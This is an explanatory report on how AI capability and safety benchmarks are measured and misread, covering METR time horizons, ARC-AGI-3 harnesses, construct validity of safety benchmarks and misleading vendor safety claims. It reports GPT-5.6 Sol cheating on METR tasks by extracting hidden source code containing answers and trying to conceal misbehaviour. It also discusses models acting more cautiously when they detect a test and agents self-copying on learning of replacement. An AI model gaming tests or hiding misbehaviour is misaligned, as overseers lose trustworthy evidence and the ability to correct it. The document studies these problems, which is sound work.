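Corrections may not reach everyone who saw the original number. In February 2026, METR announced that Anthropic's latest model could complete tasks that take people more than 14 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Two weeks later, *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) still used the February figure, although the essay was meant to clear up misunderstandings about the chart.

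Other readers apply the chart to work it doesn't cover. The Star reports that some chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. But METR's tasks come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. When METR's researchers applied the method to tasks that require an agent to look at a screen and operate a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a five-hour horizon on software tasks might have a horizon of only three to eight minutes on these. The limitations note also warns against handing a model every task shorter than its horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

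Sceptics have also read too much into METR's work. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that software developers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they thought they had been about 20% faster. According to The Star, sceptics treated this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. By early 2026, METR estimated that the tools probably made developers about 20% faster.

### What critics object

Some critics think the chart is wrong even when people read it correctly. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, questions the human times. If those are too long, the horizons are too long as well. By his count, METR had about three successful timings per task, from people it recruited mainly through its own staff's professional network. It paid them by the hour, and most would not expect to win the bonuses it offered for speed, so they had little reason to hurry. On problems from METR's own code, METR's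 engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it hired.

Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times. The intervals show how much the result changes when METR draws a different sample from its tasks, keeping the time for each task fixed.

The usual defence is that the trend matters more than any one point. If every human time is five times too long, every horizon is too, and horizons still double in the same time. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. Experts may save little time on a short task and a great deal on a long one, which would make the true trend flatter.

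To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the horizon has grown 10,000-fold, or about 13.3 doublings. That is roughly the range of task lengths in METR's original set. If METR overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of five and got the shortest right, the horizon really doubled only about 11 times, and a doubling time of seven months becomes about eight and a half. If the factor was 18, the doubling time becomes about ten months. Growth would still be exponential and fast in both cases.

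Witkin's criticism therefore weakens claims about a particular model more than it weakens the long-run trend, and he goes too far when he says the graph "cannot be saved". His criticism also weakens claims of a recent acceleration, because these rest on the longest tasks. In METR's limitations note, the author concedes that most of METR's longer tasks have only estimated human times, not measured ones, and that this could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. The author still stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months.

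### One model, three time horizons

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a test result can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result two other ways.

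| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, where data mattered most for fitting the curve.

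Counting cheating as failure measures how much work Sol completed within the rules, but it may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for getting around a test, a skill METR did not set out to measure. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

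eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) said in its headline that the score depended on the scoring rules, and gave both of METR's figures, 11 hours and 270 hours, directly below. A headline with only one figure would have quoted METR accurately, but readers would have formed very different ideas of the model depending on which figure it used. The story also explained that the hours do not measure how long the model runs.

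OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before anyone else saw it, because METR had used confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A short note above METR's summary mentions OpenAI's approval, but the warning is in a footnote at the end, where a reporter in a hurry can miss it.

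### Two scores on the same day

In METR's test of Sol, the scoring rule changed the result. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 changed with the harness, the software around a model that determines what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, published two scores on 3 September 2026, the day Astra launched. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with a standard harness used for every developer's models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

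OpenAI had argued for those features before the launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of one game. Under the official harness, no leading model had got past the first level. ARC Prize accepts that both harnesses are useful. The standard one allows a fair comparison between models, and OpenAI's shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Someone worried about dangerous abilities has good reason to look at the higher score, since a determined user can also choose the better harness.

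OpenAI's launch post put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, though the two results came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the standard harness, and a footnote mentioned that Astra had used OpenAI's own. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that this comparison spread widely, and admits that its own launch story repeated it without the caveat. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

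The harness also affects how Astra compares with its rivals. OpenAI's table gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2%, but The Next Web reports that Claude cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A reader who saw only Astra's 99.9% and Claude's 30.2% would have overestimated Astra's lead.

Reporters could have avoided the mistake on launch day, as Buntz (2026) did in the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The information they needed was public, but it was on ARC Prize's website, not in the opening paragraph of the launch post.

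### From capability to safety

The time horizon and ARC-AGI-3 both measure capability, not how often a model misbehaves or whether its safeguards work. They still influence beliefs about safety, partly because how dangerous a model is depends on what it can do. If AI could do long programming tasks well enough to build its own successors, progress might escape human control. When the Times reporter asked METR's researchers how likely such an "intelligence explosion" was to begin in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. People who fear catastrophe cite the chart as evidence, although it doesn't estimate that risk.

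Testers also combine capability results with other evidence to judge safety. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the most serious level of self-improvement risk in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because it did not trust its own time-horizon figures for Sol. A reader who took 270 hours as proof of danger, or 11.3 hours as proof of safety, would be relying on a figure that METR did not use to reach its conclusion.

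Launch announcements can make readers more likely to mistake a capable model for a safe one. OpenAI's post introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", claiming ability and good behaviour in the same phrase. Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks turn a limited technical performance into public evidence of qualities such as "reasoning" or "safety". Their argument is philosophical, and finding out how often people make that inference would require experiments with readers.

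Even direct evidence of bad behaviour can be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer such problems, since that model could have learned to hide them.

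## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Many benchmarks are named after a safety quality, such as truthfulness or fairness, and developers report the scores as evidence that a model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things nobody can observe directly. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give the example of an extraversion questionnaire, which has construct validity only if people who score high on it also behave like extraverts in real life. For a safety benchmark, the equivalent would be evidence that models with high scores do less harm when people use them.

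### One benchmark taken apart

TruthfulQA, a widely used set of 817 questions, covers something narrower than its name suggests. According to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), its makers wrote the questions to test whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. A question of this type might ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model could avoid every popular myth and still invent court cases or get a drug dose wrong, because the test barely covers such errors.

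The score also depends on how testers mark the answers. Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) had models write their own answers, which a program marked by their similarity to reference answers. When the same models answered again, the verdict changed on a median of 25% of the questions. The median was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer, a safety benchmark with a different automatic marker.

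Finally, a high score on TruthfulQA doesn't show that a model is honest, though many readers would conclude that it does. Researchers also often use the benchmark in experiments on deception. But a statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Suppose a model has learned that a herbal cure doesn't work but recommends it to a user who clearly wants to hear that it does. The same model could choose the right answer in a multiple-choice test, where no user is hoping for a particular answer.

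### Capability under another name

Ren and colleagues argue more generally that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, which is narrower than how the next section uses the word.

To test this, they first needed a single measure of capability. They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model:

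capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, which are the same for every model. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores, so models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. The sum was 4.85 for the large Mixtral 8x22B Instruct and −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. For n models without ties, the formula is

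ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models finish first to fifth on capability. On a safety benchmark, the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Four models are then one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the math scores of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The table gives some of their results for safety benchmarks, scored so that a higher score always means a safer model.

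| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that defeats safeguards | −28.4% |
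| TAP | Resisting attack prompts written by another model | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench fail the test, because a developer could raise their scores just by training a more capable model. The other six pass. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability and to the amount of computation used in training.

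However, passing shows only that a developer cannot raise the score just by making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. The biosecurity test passes even though its scores have the strongest correlation with capability in the table. More capable models know more biology, including the dangerous parts, so they score lower.

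Twenty-six models is also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 62% to 91% for TruthfulQA and from about −12% to 60% for CrowS-Pairs. TruthfulQA therefore fails fairly clearly, but CrowS-Pairs could have passed by luck. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the check as training methods change.

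A safety score that correlates highly with general capability can still be accurate. More capable models may really repeat fewer myths, which is good for their users. But someone who already knows how a model did on mathematics and medical questions learns little more from its TruthfulQA score, and has no reason to credit the developer with special work on safety.

### How a scoring rule changes what a test measures

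Ren and colleagues also show that two scoring rules can turn the same questions into different tests. Their example is calibration, which for a model means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model that says it is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. It has two parts:

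Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

At a given confidence level, a model's average Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), where c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that level. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A model that always gives 100% confidence and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.0025 + 0.0475, or 0.05. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident model scores much better because it is right more often.

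Real models show the same effect. Across chat models answering questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order, and in a different order from benchmarks of reasoning. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks agreed more closely when they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than when they shared a label.

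Weak agreement could mean that some of the benchmarks are invalid, or that their makers defined "bias" in different but reasonable ways. The labels also partly reflect the researchers' own judgment, since they had to group benchmarks whose makers described their aims in different words. Either way, readers can't assume that a model rated "less biased" on one benchmark would do better on another.

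BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is a clearer case of a test that measures something else. Suppose a passage mentions a grandfather and his grandson, and the model has to say which one is bad with phones. In the ambiguous half of BBQ, the correct answer is that the passage doesn't say, and a biased model would pick the grandfather. In the other half, the passage contains the answer, so the model mostly has to read carefully. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of 76.8% when the passage contains the answer and −37.3% when it doesn't.

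The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions whose text gives the answer, as a comparison for its ambiguous questions, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers have used these unambiguous questions as a safety metric. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like a reasoning benchmark than like other bias benchmarks. This score is often the only bias result developers report for a new commercial model, so customers may learn almost nothing about bias from the announcement.

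### Is "safety" one quality or several?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues approached the problem without any capability benchmarks. They ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models and analysed the results with item response theory, which psychologists use to study exams. The theory treats each question as having its own difficulty, b, and its own power to separate strong from weak test-takers, a. The chance that a model with ability θ passes is

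P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. "Ability" here means whatever tendency the benchmark rewards, such as refusing harmful requests.

This produced eight ability scores for each of the 134 models with complete data. The researchers then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors that could explain these scores. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation, two for 69% and three for 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their statistical checks favoured two factors over three, so they regard only the existence of at least two factors as firmly established.

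A single safety score can mislead even when it combines only two factors. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Both had negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering innocent requests that look harmful. If a tester averages several refusal benchmarks with only one over-refusal benchmark, a model can raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind, which makes it less useful.

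The factors also don't follow the benchmarks' labels. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but only three of those five belong to the refusal factor. The other two are Do-Not-Answer, which shares a factor with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench, which shares the "contextual harm" factor with a health benchmark, Health-ORSC. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two benchmarks that testers score by searching replies for particular strings of text. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format can matter more than a shared subject, so "contextual harm" may partly reflect the scoring method.

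The three distinct factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found do not rule out the claim that many safety benchmarks just measure capability. Their study had no capability benchmarks for comparison, so any of the factors could be capability. The two studies agree where they overlap. In the earlier one, TruthfulQA tracked capability and resistance to attacks did not, so we would expect truthfulness and refusal to be nearly unrelated. The later study found a correlation of 0.01 between them. The "truthfulness" factor may well be largely general capability, which researchers could test by running the same 134 models on a dozen capability benchmarks.

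### What the reviews found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review how 445 benchmarks from leading conferences were built. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned ideas such as "harmlessness", which have many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. With the rest, readers can't tell whether a model scored higher because it is better or because of chance.

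The review covered benchmarks for language models in general, and only 8.1% of them, or about 36, were about alignment. Quinn nevertheless wrote in *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*, on the news site DIGIT, that researchers had examined "over 440 AI safety benchmarks". He also wrote that around half aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. This differs slightly from what the review found, because a benchmark's makers can define a contested idea precisely even if critics prefer another definition. The 16% figure was accurate, but it applies mostly to tests of reasoning, coding and other abilities.

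The reviewers' judgments were also imprecise. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages are therefore better read as rough proportions than as exact counts.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Only 38% of the benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The review found that 81% tested only for risks their makers already knew about, often with fixed prompts, and 68% used single exchanges, although real conversations can go on for hours. Yu and colleagues regard their counts as indicating trends, but most of these percentages are far enough from 50% that small errors would not change which ones are majorities.

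### From a failure rate to a risk

Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a rate of passes and failures. Such a rate leaves out how serious each failure is, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of harm. It also leaves out how often the situation comes up in real use. To correct for this, they suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real requests that fall into the category:

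exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

One paper combined the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with the frequency of different kinds of requests in a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of real requests, so it would answer a self-harm request about once in every 90,000 requests of all kinds. It refused 84.8% of test requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93% of real requests, so it would answer one about once in every 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, about once in 800, which doesn't follow from its formula and inputs.) The model's failure rate on the test requests was about seven times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but in real use it would answer requests for sexual content about 800 times as often.

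But accounting for exposure can also mislead readers. Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times greater for Sol because the calculation used market shares of 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. A public health official might need that figure to decide which company to approach first, but a parent choosing a chatbot would be wrong to conclude from it that Sol is 14 times more dangerous to talk to.

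### Answers in a test and behaviour in use

Many safety benchmarks describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young quote one in which the model is a babysitter and can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Knowing what people approve of is enough to choose the right answer.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to questionnaires are especially poor evidence about agents. In a questionnaire, a model reads a few sentences containing every relevant fact and picks from a short list. An agent in an office might learn that its developer plans to replace it only from one line in a long stream of emails and chat messages. Nobody would tell it that it could copy itself to another machine, though it would have the tools to do so. Inferring the agent's behaviour from the questionnaire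 means assuming that the answers carry over to a system with different inputs and possible actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence against this assumption is preliminary. But anyone who reports a questionnaire score as evidence about agents needs some evidence that the assumption holds.

Their criticism extends to MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark based on text adventure games in which models can lie or seek power. MACHIAVELLI passed Ren and colleagues' test, with a capability correlation of −49.9%. So a benchmark can measure something other than capability and still be a poor guide to how agents behave.

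A test is an even worse guide if the model recognises it and changes its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should therefore be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every question, the models' estimated ability on harmful requests from HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units. A rise of that size would increase a 50% chance of passing a typical question to about 84%.

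The researchers then tried to detect the change by looking for unusual patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones, which can occur even when the total score looks normal. At a setting that would also flag 10% of ordinary models, this check caught 90% of cases in which the model was extra cautious only in its weakest category, but just 35% of those in which it was cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94% in both situations. That comparison needs a result from before the model began changing its behaviour, so it wouldn't work on a model that had recognised every previous test. The experiment also used models that were told to change their behaviour, so it doesn't show how often models do this unprompted, or whether a model trained to avoid detection would be caught.

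### What benchmarks are still good for

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five builders of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. None reported using published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on red-teaming, records of real use and feedback from users. One builder thought that companies often publicise benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Another, who had worked on mental health, said that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful.

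Only one of the five benchmark creators regularly updated his benchmark. He gave each set of questions an expiry date because AI developers may train new models on anything published online. Another had stopped planning improvements because he never found out whether anyone was using his benchmark. Five people, mostly from the researchers' own network, can't represent the whole field, but their accounts help explain why outdated benchmarks stay in circulation.

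Defenders of safety benchmarks usually argue that even a flawed one can reveal a failure. If a model gives instructions for a poison in reply to a plain request, its developer has something to fix, regardless of what the benchmark is called or how its makers chose the questions. Benchmarks are also easy to repeat. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, so a developer could check for new problems after every change to a model.

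Yu and colleagues criticize benchmarks severely but agree that they can reveal vulnerabilities. They suggest treating failure rates as lower limits on the risk in real use, but their figures show that this can't be true of every kind of risk. Claude 3 Haiku failed on 15.2% of test requests for sexual content, yet by their formula, requests for sexual content that it answers would make up only about 0.9% of all real requests. The 15.2% might be a minimum for someone who keeps trying to get past the safeguards, but it greatly overstates how often an ordinary user would see a failure.

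A perfect score is much weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 questions on a benchmark. If the questions were a random sample of what users ask, a statistician could be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 requests. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail almost 3,000 times daily. Most benchmarks don't support even that calculation, because their questions are not a random sample. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling.

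## How do safety claims mislead?

A safety benchmark may measure the wrong quality, but a company's claim can mislead people even when the measurement is sound. For example, a developer might advertise that its chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests. If its own tests showed 90%, the claim is false. If it never ran a test, the claim is unsupported, even if someone later measures 99%. If the 99% came from tests of single requests in English, the claim may be true, but a school that buys the chatbot for long conversations in Spanish would be wrong to rely on the claim.

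Critics need different evidence to show that a safety claim is false, unsupported, or true but misleading. Showing that a claim is false requires a better measurement. To show that it is unsupported, critics only need to examine the evidence the company had when it made the claim (regulators call this substantiation). If the claim is true, they have to show what customers took it to mean, and the company can reply that it never promised that.

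### A number from the wrong setting

Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised an accuracy of over 98% on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. In April 2025 the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, issued a complaint against the company. According to the FTC's notice about the case, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model behind the detector was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's users submitted marketing text. Its accuracy on non-academic text written by AI was about 53%. By the FTC's figure, the detector would have missed about 47 of every 100 AI-written articles, while a customer relying on the advertisement would have expected it to miss about two.

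The FTC alleged that the claim "was false or misleading or was not substantiated", so it did not have to choose between these faults. The notice leaves open whether the detector reached 98% on academic text. If it did, Workado advertised a true number for a setting where it didn't hold.

The FTC's own summary of the case may also mislead. The agency's director of consumer protection said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but a coin toss would also wrongly label half of all human writing as AI. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and wrongly flagged 5% of human text would be poor, but much better than a coin toss. In the notice, the 53% figure covers only AI-written text, while in the press release it covers "general-purpose content", so readers can't tell whether the comparison is fair.

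Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC's final order, approved 3–0, bars the company from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it already has competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making a claim.

Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a similar gap at a 911 emergency centre serving an American city of 900,000. The centre had adopted a tool, advertised for 55 languages, that translates text messages to and from callers. Two people who work with immigrant victims of violence tried it in their native languages, Arabic and Nepali. The tool handled only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that Arabic speakers rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin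 letters. The Nepali tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and couldn't find all the symbols he needed.

The tool can translate a sentence from a Nepali newspaper, so it does support Nepali in that sense, but a resident in danger would send something quite different. The centre's staff had little chance of noticing this in advance, because the supplier had given them no evaluation data and callers never learn that a machine is translating their words. The local press made matters worse by reporting that the fear of language barriers "may soon be a thing of the past". The researchers tried the tool on a single visit and didn't measure an error rate, so we can't determine from their account how often it fails. They do show that a city can't judge from the number of supported languages whether its residents will be understood.

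### A measure without a definition

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. These are the same number, but writing it in two forms makes the claims look like two separate reassurances.

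A hospital can learn little from the rate without knowing what Pieces counted. The company had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate applies to whole summaries, one in 100,000 allows up to 54 with a severe hallucination. If it applies to single statements, and each summary contains 20, it allows up to 1,080 severe hallucinations. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". An invented drug dose presumably would, but a summary that leaves out an allergy might not, since an omission is arguably not a hallucination.

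In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced an agreement to resolve allegations that Pieces, a healthcare AI company, had made a series of false and misleading statements. The state said the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were using the software in Texas. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The company also objected, in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products. It said the dispute concerned only how it had reported errors under its own severity scale, in an industry that has no common one.

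The lack of a common scale makes it harder for Texas to show that Pieces' rate was wrong, but it also means that no hospital could have known what the rate meant unless the company defined it, so it helps Pieces less than it seems to. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor Legal Newsline reports a rate that Texas measured itself, so the case is much less clear than Workado's. The claim may have been false, unsupported, or true under a lenient definition.

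The settlement deals mainly with that uncertainty. Pieces must disclose "the meaning or definition" of any metric it uses to advertise accuracy (quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper, 2024). *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that the company may instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable risks and misuses, and disclose any financial arrangements with people who endorse its products. Pieces paid no penalty, and the agreement ends after five years.

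### A missing denominator

Even a clearly defined measure can mislead if readers don't know what the testers divided by. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and checked every step between the question and the final score. One task asks a model to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. Out of 1,000 answers from Gemma-4, a Google model, the scoring program could read only two. Both were correct, and the benchmark left the other 998 out of the calculation:

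correct answers / readable answers = 2 / 2 = 100%

correct answers / all questions = 2 / 1,000 = 0.2%

Either figure alone would mislead a buyer, the first by suggesting that the model had mastered the task and the second by suggesting that it was useless. When the researchers standardised the prompts, the settings and the way the program extracts answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. The model could do most of the task all along, but it had given answers in a form that the program couldn't read.

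Another benchmark had the same fault in its test of how well models rate the seriousness of a vulnerability, which affected nine of the ten models. When Berriche and colleagues rescored the same answers, treating each unreadable one as the worst possible answer, scores fell by a median of 55.9 percentage points. Their rule is harsh, since an unreadable answer may be correct, but it counts every question.

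Scoring faults can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a benchmark that limited answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words). The online service that ran the model required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed, and the scoring program counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a fault like this would make a capable model look harmless.

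Berriche and colleagues examined tests of general security knowledge but didn't check whether the same faults are as common in safety benchmarks. A customer would find that hard to check herself. The researchers needed 72 settings to reproduce the eight benchmarks, and they couldn't recover 44 of them from the documentation alone.

### No failures found

A developer may also truthfully report that it tested a model 1,000 times and saw no failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, as with a perfect score on 1,000 benchmark questions, but readers easily take the report to mean that the model doesn't fail.

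Call the model's true failure rate p. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A clean record is unsurprising if p is tiny and very surprising if p is large. Statisticians usually draw the line where a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So the highest failure rate that fits the clean record is

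p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all 1,000 tests, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on its true failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
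| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Passing 1,000 tests is consistent with a model that would fail 30,000 times in 10 million uses, and also with one that would never fail. Anyone who treats the limit of 30,000 failures as an estimate makes the opposite mistake to the developer's, by claiming that the tests show more risk than they do.

Pieces advertised the rate in the last row of the table, fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries. To support that claim, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At two minutes each, this would take one clinician 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A hospital could have learned a lot about the claim by asking how many summaries the company had checked.

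The rule also holds only if the tests are random draws from the requests people will really make, and they seldom are. Testers often have to write their questions before a product goes on sale, when nobody has a record of how customers use it. Afterwards the developer has such a record but may be unable to share it, because users' conversations are private. So testers write about the risks they already know, usually in tidy standard language. A translation tool could pass 1,000 tests in Devanagari script even if none of them resembled the messages that Nepali speakers near the 911 centre send.

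People who want to cause harm keep trying until some wording works, so a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million requests may turn up quickly once attackers look for it. Tests are also often not independent of each other. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios, which the testers run repeatedly. If an agent behaves the same way every time it meets a scenario, the repeats add almost nothing, and a clean record provides about as much evidence as 25 tests. The true failure rate could still be about 11%.

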